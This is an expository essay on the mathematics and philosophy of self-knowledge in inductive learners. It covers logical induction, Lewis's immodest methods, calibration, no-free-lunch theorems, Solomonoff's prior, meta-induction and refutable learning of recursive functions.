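The prices come from a computation, so the proof search can eventually establish what any price was. The reasoner can therefore trade in sentences about its own prices. The introspection theorem concerns an efficiently generated list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … and bounds aₙ and bₙ for each day. Choose any efficiently computable margins δₙ that shrink to zero. The theorem guarantees error limits εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that on every day n:

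1. If aₙ + δₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ − δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") > 1 − εₙ.
2. If Pₙ(φₙ) is at or below aₙ − δₙ, or at or above bₙ + δₙ, then Pₙ("aₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < bₙ") < εₙ.

Suppose that on some late day the reasoner gives a credence of 0.70 to the statement that a certain program will halt, and that the margin that day is 0.001. The reasoner is then nearly certain that its credence lies between 0.69 and 0.71, because it is inside those bounds by more than the margin. It is also nearly certain that its credence does not lie between 0.75 and 0.80. But if the lower bound is exactly 0.70, neither part of the theorem applies, and the reasoner may be quite unsure whether its credence is above 0.70. If its credence were 0.7004 and stayed there, the margin would eventually shrink below 0.0004, and the reasoner would learn that its credence was above 0.70.

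A trader enforces these beliefs. It checks whether the price of the original sentence lies between the bounds. If the sentence about that price is too cheap, the trader buys it and holds it until the search confirms it. The margin is necessary because the trader's orders can't jump from zero to a large purchase when a price crosses a bound.

The theorem also holds for liar sentences. Suppose that for each day n there is a sentence equivalent to "the price of this sentence on day n is below 0.70". If the price were clearly below 0.70, the sentence would be true and traders would buy, and if it were clearly above, the sentence would be false and they would sell. The prices therefore get so close to 0.70 that no efficient trader can reliably tell which side they will fall on, though anyone with enough computing power can work it out afterwards. Christiano and his co-authors needed the same small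 imprecision, but here the reasoner is a program that someone could write down.

An inductor can also learn about behaviour of its own that it never observes. What its algorithm would do with a different stream of proved sentences is also a computation, so the inductor can assign prices to statements about it. If an efficient program lists true and provable statements of this kind, their prices tend to 1, like those of any other theorems. The inductor can therefore learn more kinds of facts about itself than an agent that only watches its own actions, though it gains a growing collection of separate facts rather than a complete description of its behaviour.

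### Trusting a later self

To trust itself, a reasoner needs beliefs about its own future beliefs. One theorem shows that, over time, the probability a logical inductor assigns to a sentence approaches the probability it expects to assign later. So it won't keep believing that a sentence is unlikely while expecting to find it likely tomorrow.

That condition is too weak to count as trust. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) imagine a reasoner that gives φ a probability of 0.5. It expects to find out whether φ is true, and then to give φ probability 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. The average of those future beliefs is 0.5, so the condition holds, even though the reasoner expects to become certain of the wrong answer.

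The self-trust theorem rules this out. Let q be the price that the inductor will give to φₙ on some later day, and let pₙ be a threshold. Let I(q) be 0 if q is at most pₙ and 1 if q is at least pₙ + δₙ, with a straight line in between. Write 1(φₙ) for the quantity that is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false, and Eₙ for the inductor's expected value on day n. Then

Eₙ[1(φₙ) · I(q)] ≳ pₙ · Eₙ[I(q)],

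where ≳ means that the left side can fall short of the right side only by an amount that shrinks to zero as n grows. For example, suppose the threshold is 0.70 and the inductor gives a 40% chance to its later price being clearly above it. It must then give at least about 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 to "the later price is clearly above 0.70 and φₙ is true". In other words, if it learned only that its later price would be above 0.70, it would already give φₙ a probability of at least about 0.70, even if it now considers φₙ unlikely.

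The theorem uses the gradual switch I(q) because of liar sentences. If φₙ is equivalent to "my later price for this sentence is below 0.5", then learning that the later price is exactly 0.5 proves φₙ false. A reasoner that knows its later price exactly should therefore disagree with that price. The theorem gives the inductor only blurred access to the later price, so the inductor has no reason to disagree with it.

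If an inductor learns that it will assign a sentence a probability above 0.99 tomorrow, it can assign roughly that probability today without seeing a proof. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this because the inductor never concludes that the sentence must be true. Weaver's machine lacked something close to this ability when its assistant reported a proof that the machine hadn't seen.

### Trusting a successor

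An agent that builds a successor has to approve the successor's choices as well as its beliefs, and a related theorem of Garrabrant and his co-authors helps with this. Suppose X is the value of a bundle of goods, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the inductor learned that it would later expect X to be above 0.70, its expectation today would roughly match the later one. An agent that chooses by expected value could therefore let its later self pick between bundles without predicting which one it would pick.

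Demski, Hsia and Rapoport require results about trust to cover successors whose choices an agent can't predict, which makes this kind of theorem attractive. Reflective oracles don't meet the requirement, because they let an agent work out its successor's choice in advance. Demski has also lost interest in the Löbian approach. He thinks expected value describes agents better than a rule requiring a proof of safety for every action, and that probabilistic results can be strong enough. A limited theorem of this kind exists for agents that use a logical inductor to make decisions.

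The self-trust theorem applies to the same inductor after more time to think. It doesn't cover a successor that has a different program, has different goals, or divides the world into different concepts. Demski wants to extend the theory to people who are uncertain about their own values and have to decide whether to trust an AI system, which is even further from what the theorem covers.

### When the guarantees apply

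All these results describe long-run behavior. Changing an inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor, so an inductor could assign absurd probabilities to claims about itself for its first billion days and still satisfy every theorem.

No general formula can give the day by which an inductor will have learned a given theorem. Suppose a program could compute, for each sentence φ and each tolerance ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is provable. Someone could then run two searches at once, one for a proof of φ and one for a tolerance ε and a later day on which the price is at or below 1 − ε. If φ has no proof, its price settles below 1, so the second search succeeds. One of the searches would always finish and show whether φ is provable, which no program can do for every sentence. A user who sees the reasoner report a credence of 0.70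 therefore can't use these theorems to tell whether it has learned to report its credences accurately yet.

The algorithm is also far too slow to run. To test a set of prices, it checks the firm's possible gains under every combination of truth values for the sentences the firm trades. With only 100 sentences there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and the algorithm may have to test a vast number of price sets before it finds one that works. It also cannot choose which questions to work on. Garrabrant and his co-authors call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

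### Estimates backed by arguments

Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the way their inductor updates its beliefs isn't very transparent. A price of 0.70 comes without reasons that anyone could inspect. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) look for a method that would base its estimates on explicit arguments. A *heuristic estimator* is a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, it always gives an answer, and a new argument can change that answer.

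Its basic tool is to treat two things as independent until an argument shows how they are related. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so a first guess is that x and x + 2 are both prime with probability 1/(ln N)². But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd and so more likely to be prime. This argument and similar ones raise the estimate by about 30%. For x and x + 1, the same first guess is badly wrong, because one of the two is always even.

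Such reasoning could help a learner describe its own behaviour on more inputs than it could test. Christiano and colleagues use the example of SHA-256, a standard program that scrambles data into 256 bits. There are about 10⁷⁷ inputs of 256 bits, so nobody can try them all to see whether any produces an output of all zeros. Treating each output bit as an independent coin toss gives a chance of about 63% that at least one does. A learner with access to its own code could similarly estimate the chance that some input would make it give a particular rare answer.

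Heuristic estimators might also avoid the obstacle that Löb's theorem poses to self-trust. To trust itself, an estimator only has to expect its errors to average out to zero. It doesn't have to assume that its conclusions are true, since they are all open to revision. For example, a sentence might be equivalent to "the estimator's guess from these arguments is below one half". Running the estimator shows whether the sentence is true, and a record of the run can serve as a further argument that corrects the first guess. The two guesses differ but don't contradict each other, because they rest on different arguments.

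This argument is about a program that nobody has written. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, but they know of no estimator with all six. They also expect that valid arguments will sometimes make an estimate worse, so further thought would not be guaranteed to bring even a good estimator closer to the truth.

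### The order of the traders as a bias

The logical induction algorithm works with any computable list that includes every efficient trader at least once. The order of the list is therefore a free choice that acts as an inductive bias. The first trader has a weight of about one half, while the twentieth has a weight of about one millionth and doesn't enter the market until day 20.

Suppose the list of proved statements also includes observations, such as the bits 0, 1, 1, 0 on the first four days. One trader bets that the record repeats the block 011, and another bets that it repeats 0110. If the first trader is at the top of the list of traders and the second is twentieth, only the first can influence the price of "the fifth bit is 1" on day 4. If they swap places, only the second can. If later bits prove one of them wrong, that trader loses money, and its position matters less and less.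 But if the proof search never settles a sentence, nothing corrects the order's influence on its price, and two inductors with different orders can price it differently forever.

The order of the traders can affect choices in the same way. Suppose the agent that chooses between five and ten dollars uses an inductor to estimate what each choice would bring. If the traders near the top of the list bet that taking the ten would bring nothing, the agent takes the five. It never tests the bet about the ten, so those traders never lose money on it. A different order would produce an agent that takes the ten, so one could describe this as a preference built into the order. That description fits the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't help a designer who wanted the agent to take the ten.

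Putting a trader late in the list saves no computation in the long run. A tiny fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited, so the algorithm must eventually simulate every trader. One possible remedy is to admit only traders that are simple by some measure and list the simplest first. The reasoner would then be safe only from simple traders, and its designer would have to choose the measure of simplicity.

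An inductor could easily state the order of its traders, because a short program generates the list and the inductor's own code can include that program. A computation can confirm a fact such as "The twentieth trader on my list is this program", so the inductor can learn to assign it the correct probability.

The inductor could also assess the order to some extent. Running the algorithm with a different order on past data is another finite computation, and the inductor can hold beliefs about which order would have made fewer errors. In the long run, those beliefs will be right whatever order it started with. The claim that its order will suit data it hasn't yet seen is a fit claim, which no computation on past data can settle. The inductor's answer depends on its current prices, which its order helped to set. Another inductor with the same record but a different order could reach a different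 answer. The theorems hold for both, so they give no reason to prefer either.

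## The view that knowing a bias does not justify it

An agent can know its bias in full and still have no good reason to rely on it, as with the order of an inductor's traders. David Hume identified this difficulty in the eighteenth century. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald reconstruct it, his argument rules out two ways of defending learning from experience. A deductive proof that it will work is impossible, because it could fail without contradiction. An argument from its past successes is circular, because it assumes that the past is a guide to the future.

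A learner that can reason about itself may seem to have another option. It can use its own method to estimate and compare the accuracy of various methods, including its own.

### Methods that recommend themselves

The philosopher David Lewis examines this idea in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). He treats an inductive method as a rule that assigns every hypothesis a degree of belief given any evidence. Such a method can estimate a quantity, such as the speed of a racehorse, by averaging its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. It can estimate the accuracy of inductive methods in the same way. A method *recommends* whichever methods it estimates to be at least as accurate as any other, and it is *immodest* if it recommends itself.

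Lewis argues that nobody can stably trust a method unless it is immodest, meaning that it estimates no other method to be more accurate than itself. Suppose someone trusts method A, and A estimates that B is more accurate. Because they trust A, they should accept this estimate and switch to B. If B estimates that C is more accurate still, they should switch again, and so on until they reach an immodest method.

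However, immodesty is easy to achieve. Lewis borrows an example from the philosopher S. F. Barker, in which a crystal-gazer asks her crystal ball whether crystal-gazing is reliable and sees the answer "Yes". Although a method must be immodest to deserve trust, many untrustworthy methods are immodest too. The requirement is more helpful in choosing a method when fewer methods meet it.

### Carnap's family of methods

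To find out, Lewis turned to a family of methods that Rudolf Carnap had described in 1952. Suppose a population contains things of k kinds, and a learner has seen s of them, sᵢ of which belong to kind i. Each method in the family has a caution value λ. It adds λ imaginary observations, divided equally among the kinds, and uses the resulting proportion as its prediction:

P(the next thing is of kind i) = (sᵢ + λ/k) / (s + λ)

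Suppose a bag contains red and blue marbles, and 8 of the first 10 drawn are red. With λ = 0, the probability that the next marble is red is 8/10 = 0.80. With λ = 2, it is 9/12 = 0.75. With an infinite λ, it is 0.50, and the learner ignores its data. Once the kinds are fixed, a learner of this type can state its whole bias as a single number, λ.

The accuracy measure also came from Carnap. It considers every sample of some fixed size from the population, lets each method estimate the share of each kind from each sample, and averages the squared errors. Caution pays off if the kinds are about equally common, and does harm if one kind dominates. A method's recommendation therefore depends on how uneven it takes the population to be. Let R be the sum of the squared shares of the kinds. With two kinds, R is 1/2 if they are equally common and 1 if everything belongs to one kind. Lewis shows that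 a method recommends the caution value

λ′ = (1 − E[R]) / (E[R] − 1/k),

where E[R] is the method's own estimate of R.

In a large population, R is the probability that two randomly chosen things are of the same kind. After 8 reds in 10, the learner with λ = 2 assigns probability 9/12 × 10/13 to the next two marbles both being red and 3/12 × 4/13 to both being blue. Its estimate of R is the sum, 102/156, or about 0.654, so the recommended value λ′ is 0.346/0.154 = 2.25. The learner therefore estimates that a slightly more cautious method would be more accurate than its own.

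If the learner switches to 2.25, that method then selects about 2.36, and further switches approach 2.46. For these data the formula simplifies to λ′ = (λ + 4)(λ + 16)/(λ + 46). Setting λ′ equal to λ gives 26λ = 64, so 32/13, or about 2.46, is the only finite value that the method leaves unchanged. With this value, the probability that the next marble is red is about 0.74.

Lewis proves that for any sample, exactly one method in Carnap's family is immodest by this measure. A learner could choose its bias by examining itself for immodesty, but this would not always give it the right one. If the sample is empty or contains only one kind, the immodest method is the one with λ = 0. After a single red marble, this method assigns probability 1 to the next one being red. Before any marbles are drawn, it assigns probability 1 to any two of them matching.

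After ten reds in a sample of ten, the learner with λ = 2 recommends a λ of about 0.39, and every other positive λ also recommends a value smaller than itself. With an empty sample, the recommended value is much closer to the original. In a population of 1,000 things, λ = 2 then recommends about 1.994. Lewis thought it clearly unreasonable to use λ = 0 in these cases. He kept the requirement of immodesty and suggested changing the accuracy measure, the family of methods, or both.

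In *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models* (1972), Spielman replied that the argument contains a conceptual error. According to Lewis's *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974), Spielman held that an estimate of accuracy should disregard circumstances that the evidence rules out. For example, once the learner has seen 8 reds in 10, it shouldn't matter how well a method would have done with 3 reds in 10.

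This correction makes every method in the family immodest. In the simplest case, only the estimate from the actual sample counts. The learner with λ = 2 estimates the share of red marbles at 0.75 and expects a squared error of about 0.0144. It calculates that a rival estimate of 0.80 has an expected squared error 0.05², or 0.0025, higher than its own, and that any other estimate also does worse than 0.75. Spielman concluded that the criterion is "of no value" for choosing a method. Lewis had considered a similar change in 1971 and thought that λ = 0 would still win on an empty sample, but three years later he accepted that Spielman's proof covers any evidence.

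### Why every coherent prior recommends itself

Spielman's result is an instance of a more general fact about measures of accuracy. A scoring rule gives each degree of belief a penalty that depends on what turns out to be true. The Brier score, which meteorologists have long used, is the squared distance from the truth. If a learner gives rain a probability b, the penalty it expects for a forecast of c is

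b(1 − c)² + (1 − b)c² = b(1 − b) + (c − b)².

The expected penalty is smallest when c equals b, so the learner expects its own forecast to do best. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if every coherent learner expects its own probabilities to receive a lower penalty than any others.

In *Accuracy and Coherence*, the philosopher James Joyce adapts an argument from Allan Gibbard for using only such rules. Someone with modest beliefs is committed to thinking that some other set of beliefs would be more accurate. Joyce compares this to saying "X, but I don't believe X". Believing that each face of a fair die has a probability of 1/6 is plainly reasonable, so a good measure of accuracy shouldn't make that belief modest.

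The plain distance from the truth fails this test. Someone who gives "the die won't land on six" a probability of 5/6 expects a penalty of about 0.28 for that belief, but only 0.17 for being certain of it. The same is true of the other faces, so this person would expect a lower penalty for being certain that no face will come up. Other powers of the distance also fail. Someone whose degree of belief is 0.75 expects the lowest penalty from a degree of belief of about 0.63 with the cube, and 0.90 with the power 1.5.

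This is a good reason to use strictly proper rules, but it means that no one can use immodesty to choose between coherent priors. For example, the learner that favours "repeat 011" over "repeat 0110" by 3 to 1 gives a fifth bit of 1 a probability of 0.75 after the bits 0110. A second learner favours "repeat 0110" by 3 to 1, so its probability is 0.25. Under the Brier score, the first expects a penalty of 0.1875 for itself and 0.4375 for the second, and the second expects the reverse. Both calculations are correct. They show that the learners are coherent, but not which prior suits the source of the bits.

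### Forecasters who must expect to be right

A forecaster is *calibrated* if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days for which the forecast is 30%, and likewise for every other percentage. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), proves that a coherent forecaster who updates daily must assign probability 1 to being calibrated. The same holds for any infinite selection of days, such as those that follow a rainy day, as long as each day is chosen using only information available beforehand.

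Dawid thinks the theorem creates a serious problem for the theory of coherence. Suppose that each day a forecaster names a temperature that he thinks tomorrow's maximum is equally likely to fall above or below. According to his prior, the results are like tosses of a fair coin. If the maximum is above his figure on 800 days out of 1,000, an onlooker would conclude that his figures are too low. But he must still give probability 1/2 to the next maximum being above his figure. That figure already reflects the whole record under his prior, so any further correction would make him incoherent. Dawid calls this a paradox because no realistic forecaster is that confident of his own calibration.

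One of Dawid's examples is a forecaster who has seen r rainy days in n and gives rain the next day a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2). This is Carnap's method with two kinds and λ = 2. Suppose that nine days in ten match the day before. About half of all days are then rainy, so the forecasts approach 50% and pass a simple calibration check. But it rains on 90% of the days that follow a rainy day, and the forecast for those days is still about 50%. The forecaster's prior gave such a mismatch probability zero. Because the prior treats the order of the days as irrelevant, no amount of such data can correct it.

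Dawid doubted that any coherent prior could be calibrated on every possible sequence, and Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none can. For any prior, there could be weather in which the true chance of rain is 50 percentage points above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and 50 points below it otherwise. It would then rain on 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%. This construction is similar to Legg's sequence, which makes a predictor wrong at every step, but it is probabilistic.

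A Bayesian learner must also be certain in advance that it will converge on the truth. Sterkenburg states the standard theorem that if a prior gives some weight to each hypothesis on a list, and one of them is true, then with probability 1 the learner's forecasts converge to the true probabilities. The learner is certain of converging because its overall beliefs are an average over the hypotheses on its list. It cannot use the theorem to check whether the true hypothesis is on that list.

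Sterkenburg and Grünwald report results by the philosopher Gordon Belot that hold for several definitions of success. For any computable learner, there is another that succeeds in all the same cases and more. There is also an "evil twin" that succeeds only where the first learner fails.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

The computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the first no-free-lunch theorems for learning in the 1990s. In a simple version, there are m possible inputs, each with a correct label of 0 or 1. A learner sees the labels of n < m inputs and guesses the rest. Every learner gets exactly half of these guesses wrong on average over all 2ᵐ ways of labelling the inputs.

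The proof generalises the tie over the two untasted kinds of oatmeal. The learner makes the same guesses for all labellings that agree on the n inputs it has seen, and each guess about an unseen input is wrong in exactly half of those labellings. Wolpert and Schaffer's own version also allows partly random labels.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Engineers often choose between methods by *cross-validation*, which sets aside part of the data and picks the method that predicts that part best. On Wolpert's view, this has no more formal justification than "anti-cross-validation", which picks the method that predicts that part worst.

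Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that weighting all labellings equally amounts to assuming that each label is an independent coin toss, in which case nobody can learn anything about the unseen inputs. A learner that made this assumption would be Carnap's learner with an infinite λ. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz calls people who adopt this prior "strongly biased" because they are certain in advance that the world is irregular.

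Wolpert replied that users of an algorithm have to show that the real distribution of problems favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that he has to justify his own distribution too, and they doubt that objective probabilities for whole learning problems make much sense.

A weaker theorem doesn't need the equal weighting. For every learner that takes only data as input, there is a problem on which it does badly and some other learner does well. In a textbook version, if a learner sees at most half as many examples as there are possible inputs, its expected error on some problem is at least 1/4, although another learner makes no errors on that problem. Every fixed bias therefore fails on some problems that a different bias would solve.

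### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's main reply concerns the many standard algorithms that take a set of hypotheses, or *model*, from the user. We can then ask how well an algorithm does with whatever model it receives. *Empirical risk minimisation* picks the hypothesis in the set that makes the fewest errors on the examples. If the examples are independent draws from one source, its expected error rate on new cases exceeds that of the best hypothesis in the set by at most

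√(ln H / 2n),

where H is the number of hypotheses and n the number of examples. With 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 examples, this is about 1.9 percentage points, whatever the source is like. The opposite algorithm, which picks the hypothesis with the most errors, gets equally close to the worst hypothesis in the set. Anyone with reason to believe that the set contains a good hypothesis therefore has reason to use the first algorithm rather than the second. There is a similar proof that cross-validation beats anti-cross-validation.

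A learner could prove this guarantee about itself, and the proof wouldn't rely on the learner's own prior, as an immodest method's assessment of itself does. But the proof doesn't show that the set contains a good hypothesis or that the examples are independent draws from one source. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that a defence of these assumptions would rest on earlier inferences with their own assumptions, which threatens an endless regress.

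Sterkenburg and Grünwald still think something has been gained, and draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober's diagnosis of where Hume went wrong. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, such as "nature is uniform". A more limited assumption is easier to examine. A doctor can investigate whether her patients resemble those in a drug trial, for example, but it is hard to see how anyone could investigate the uniformity of nature. This helps most when the bias is a separate input that people can discuss, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge that algorithm and model are much harder to separate in deep neural networks.

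### Solomonoff's prior and the choice of machine

Solomonoff's prior seems to avoid the question of which model to use, because it includes every computable hypothesis. It also guarantees a limit on how much worse its predictions can be than those of any hypothesis it includes. Sterkenburg measures error with the logarithmic score, which penalizes a predictor one bit for giving probability 1/2 to what happened, two bits for giving it 1/4, and so on. If the prior gives a hypothesis weight w, the total penalty of a predictor using the prior is at most log₂(1/w) bits greater than that hypothesis's on any sequence, because the predictor's probability for the whole sequence is a weighted sum that includes w times the hypothesis's probability. The predictor can therefore never do more than 100 bits worse than a hypothesis with weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, however long the sequence becomes.

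The prior still makes assumptions despite the guarantee. Sterkenburg points out that the computability of the data source is already an assumption about the world, and a hard one to evaluate. By Putnam's argument, no program can offer the same guarantee against every computable rival.

The weights also depend on which universal machine defines the length of a program. Suppose "repeat 011" takes 5 bits and "repeat 0110" takes 15 on one machine, and the lengths are swapped on another. If these are the only two hypotheses, then after the data 0110 the first machine's predictor gives a probability of 0.999 that the fifth bit is 1, and the second machine's predictor gives 0.001. Universal machines can simulate one another, so program lengths on any two of them differ by at most a constant, but we can make that constant as large as we like by choosing the machines. Sterkenburg notes that for any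 two such predictors, there are infinite sequences on which their predictions never converge.

Sterkenburg doubts that the predictor succeeds because it favours simple hypotheses, a preference one might cite to defend a particular machine. Mathematicians can describe the same class of priors without mentioning short programs, and the proof of convergence requires only that every hypothesis receives some weight.

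He also thinks the advice to approximate Solomonoff's predictor is nearly empty, because for any working predictor, someone could design a universal machine on which that predictor counts as an approximation. The choice of machine is therefore an inductive bias like any other, and the theorems support every choice equally.

### Following whichever method has done best

In the twentieth century Hans Reichenbach proposed a more modest defence of induction. He accepted that nobody can prove induction will succeed, but thought it might be possible to prove that it will succeed if any method does. Sterkenburg reports that Reichenbach's version was ultimately unconvincing. Schurz has since developed a stronger one, *meta-induction*, from mathematical work on combining the advice of experts.

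A meta-inductive learner combines the predictions of several methods, giving more weight to those that have done better so far. It can do this by treating the methods as hypotheses and updating their weights by Bayes' rule. If it starts with eight equally weighted methods, its total penalty will never exceed that of the best method by more than log₂ 8 = 3 bits, by the same argument as for Solomonoff's predictor. This holds on every sequence, including one that an adversary designed to mislead the learner. If the eight methods are Carnap's with different values of the caution parameter λ, the learner's total penalty stays within 3 bits of the lowest of the eight, even if the data are coin tosses and the best value of λ is infinite.

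Schurz then adds that ordinary inductive methods have so far predicted better than clairvoyance and other rivals, so a meta-inductive learner should now favour them. He argues that this isn't circular, because mathematics, rather than past success, supports the rule for weighting methods.

This improves considerably on immodesty, since a crystal-gazer can't prove anything similar about her crystal ball. But the guarantee compares the learner only with the methods it tracks. If they all predict badly, so will the learner. The guarantee also concerns total penalties, so it doesn't show that the method now in the lead will do well tomorrow. If that method starts to fail and another does well, the learner will eventually shift its weight to the other, but this doesn't answer Hume's question of why we should expect tomorrow to resemble today.

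The list of methods and their starting weights are themselves an inductive bias. A good method that starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ may build up a lead of almost 1,000 bits before the learner follows it. The learner can at least calculate this limit for each method on its list. If it included every computable method, the combination would no longer be computable, as with Solomonoff's predictor.

### Facts instead of rules

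The philosopher John Norton rejects the search for a universal method of induction, and argues in *The Problem of Induction* that the problem affects only inductive logics built on universal rules. On his account, an inductive inference is good because of facts about its particular subject. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, we can infer that all bismuth does, because bismuth is an element and samples of an element generally share a melting point. If a few samples of wax melt at 91 °C, we can't infer that all wax does, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. The two inferences have the same form, so form can't be what makes the first one good.

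The fact about elements rests on other inductive inferences, which depend on further facts. Norton doesn't think this chain needs to end in a foundation. He holds that the facts of a mature science can support one another, as the stones of an arch do, without being viciously circular.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it is far from clear that this avoids the regress. They also disagree with Norton's rejection of all formal schemes for induction, including the Bayesian one. Another worry is that the crystal-gazer's beliefs also support themselves, since she uses the ball to justify her belief in the ball. Norton's defenders can point out that the support for a melting point depends on thermometers, chemical analysis and the periodic table, any of which could have conflicted with it, while the crystal ball has faced no such test.

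That difference is important, but anyone who counts it in favour of chemistry must already believe that claims that have survived many independent tests are likely to survive more. Hume would ask what justifies that belief. Norton's account is more convincing as a description of how scientists defend a particular assumption than as an answer to Hume. To defend a bias in this way, a learner would need to know more than its own code. For example, it would need to know facts about elements to defend generalising from three samples of bismuth.

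## Whether a learner can tell when a problem is beyond it

Legg's theorem rules out proving in advance that a particular learner has a very wide range. A learner might still notice, while working on a problem, that the problem is outside its range, and tell its user. Whether it can do this depends on what it can learn and on how final the announcement has to be.

### Learning in the limit

The usual setting is the one in which some learners can learn programs for themselves. The learner guesses a program after each new value of a computable function, and it succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on a correct program. E. Mark Gold introduced this standard in the 1960s and called it learning *in the limit*.

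A learner can succeed in this sense without ever being able to confirm it. Suppose a learner always guesses that all remaining values will be zero. On the data 5, 3, 0, 0, 0, … its guess is correct from the second value onwards and never changes. But even after a million zeros the next value could be a 7, so the learner can never safely report success. Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) note in their survey *Learning Recursive Functions* that in general no algorithm can decide whether a learner's guesses have settled.

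A stricter definition requires the learner to mark its final guess as final, which greatly reduces what it can learn. Call a function an *accumulation point* of a class if, for every n, some other function in the class has the same first n values. For example, the all-zero function is an accumulation point of the class of functions that are zero from some point on. If a learner marks its guess as final after seeing the first n values of an accumulation point, it will mark the same guess as final for another function in the class that shares those values, and the guess will be wrong for at least one of the two functions. So a learner that must mark its final guess cannot learn any class that contains one of its own accumulation points.

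Even a learner that doesn't have to announce anything has functions it cannot learn. Suppose some learner could learn every computable function. After any finite record, it would have to learn both the function that continues with 0s and the one that continues with 1s. These need different final guesses, so some continuation of the record makes the learner change its guess. A program can search for such a continuation, add it to the record, and repeat the search from the longer record. The result is a computable function on which the learner keeps changing its guess forever, so it doesn't learn that function.

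### Three ways to refuse

Jain, Kinber and colleagues (2001), in *Refutable Inductive Inference of Recursive Functions*, study learners that must either learn a function or signal that they can't. The motivation comes partly from Karl Popper's view that scientific hypotheses must be open to refutation. It is also practical, since a user who knows that a learner has failed can change the learner, give it other hypotheses or ask for less. In addition to programs, these learners can output a special refusal symbol. There are three versions of the requirement, and each applies to every computable function:

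1. *Once and for good.* If the learner can't learn the function, it refuses at some point and never guesses again. It never refuses a function that it can learn.
2. *In the limit.* The learner may refuse, go back to guessing and refuse again, but only finitely many times. If it can't learn the function, it must end by refusing forever.
3. *Infinitely often.* If the learner can't learn the function, it refuses infinitely many times, possibly with guesses in between.

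A learner that meets any of these requirements never settles on a wrong program. Jain and colleagues call this the Correctness Lemma, and it follows from the definitions. If the learner settled on a wrong program, it would have failed to learn the function and would have to refuse infinitely often, but then it wouldn't have settled on a program.

The third version is equivalent to *reliable* learning, an idea from the 1970s, which requires only that a learner's guesses never settle unless the final guess is right. To turn a reliable learner into one that refuses infinitely often, we make it refuse whenever it would change its guess. To convert back, we replace a refusal after n values with the guess "program number n". If the learner refuses infinitely often, these numbers grow without limit, so the guesses never settle.

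### When a refusal can be final

A learner can handle, with a single, final refusal, the class containing the all-zero function and every function that is 0 up to some point and 1 from then on. While it sees only zeros, it guesses the all-zero function. When the first 1 appears, it guesses that all later values will be 1. It refuses as soon as a 1 is followed by anything other than 1, or a value other than 0 or 1 appears. For example, it must not refuse after 0, 0, 1, 1, because a function in the class begins that way, but it may refuse for good after 0, 0, 1, 0, because no function in the class does.

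Even a learner designed only for the functions that do switch to 1 must also learn the all-zero function. Any run of zeros could still be followed by ones, so the learner can't refuse while it has seen only zeros, and it must learn or refuse every function. Jain and colleagues show that the same holds for any class that a learner can handle with a final refusal, and that we can always add the class's accumulation points. But if a learner has to announce its successes, its class can't contain any accumulation points. The ability to recognise success therefore doesn't imply the ability to recognise failure, or vice versa.

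### Functions that end in zeros

A learner can learn the class of all functions that are 0 from some point on by always guessing that the remaining values are 0. But any finite record, such as 4, 1, 7, 7, 2, fits this class, because zeros could follow it forever. A learner for this class can therefore never refuse for good. If it had to either learn or refuse every computable function, it would have to learn them all, which is impossible.

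Letting the learner take back its refusals finitely many times doesn't help. After any record, at least two functions in the class are still possible, such as the one that continues with only zeros and the one that continues with a single 1 and then zeros. The learner must settle on different guesses for them, so some continuation of the record makes it change its output, whether that output is a guess or a refusal. As before, a program can find such continuations one after another and join them. On the resulting function, the learner changes its output forever, so it never settles on a program or a refusal. The argument works for any class in which every finite record fits some member.

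The third kind of refusal is possible here. The learner guesses zeros and refuses once each time a non-zero value arrives. The refusals eventually stop if the function ends in zeros, but continue forever if it doesn't, which is when the learner can't learn it. A user watching for a finite time can't tell which case this is, because even the thousandth refusal may be the last.

The second kind of refusal is needed for a smaller class, the functions whose values are all non-zero up to some point and all zero afterwards. A learner can refuse while every value is non-zero, guess zeros once the first 0 appears, and refuse forever if a non-zero value follows a 0. It changes its output at most twice. A single, final refusal would not be enough, because a record of non-zero values always fits some function in the class, so the learner could never refuse on a function that is never 0. It would have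 to learn every computable function of that kind, which is as hard as learning every computable function, since adding 1 to each value turns any function into one that is never 0. Jain and colleagues use these two classes to prove that each weaker kind of refusal lets a learner cover every class that the stronger kinds do, and some that they don't.

Refusals also make learners easier to combine. Given two learners whose refusals are permanent, a third can follow the first until it refuses and then follow the second, and it will learn everything that either of them can. Ordinary learners can't always be combined. One learner can learn all the functions that are zero from some point on, and another can learn all the functions whose first value is the code number of a program for the function, by guessing that program. Zeugmann and Zilles show that no single learner can learn both classes.

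### A program that may be slow or stuck

Some classes that are easy to learn don't allow even the weakest kind of refusal. One is the class of functions whose values are all 0 or 1, and in which the position of the first 1 is the code number of a program for the whole function. A learner waits for the first 1, at position i, and guesses program i. It needs only one guess and can announce it as final.

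Functions outside the class cause the difficulty. If program i outputs a value that contradicts the data, the learner can refuse. But the learner may be left waiting for the program's next value. The program may be slow, and the guess could still be right, or it may run forever, which would make the guess wrong. No general method can tell these cases apart.

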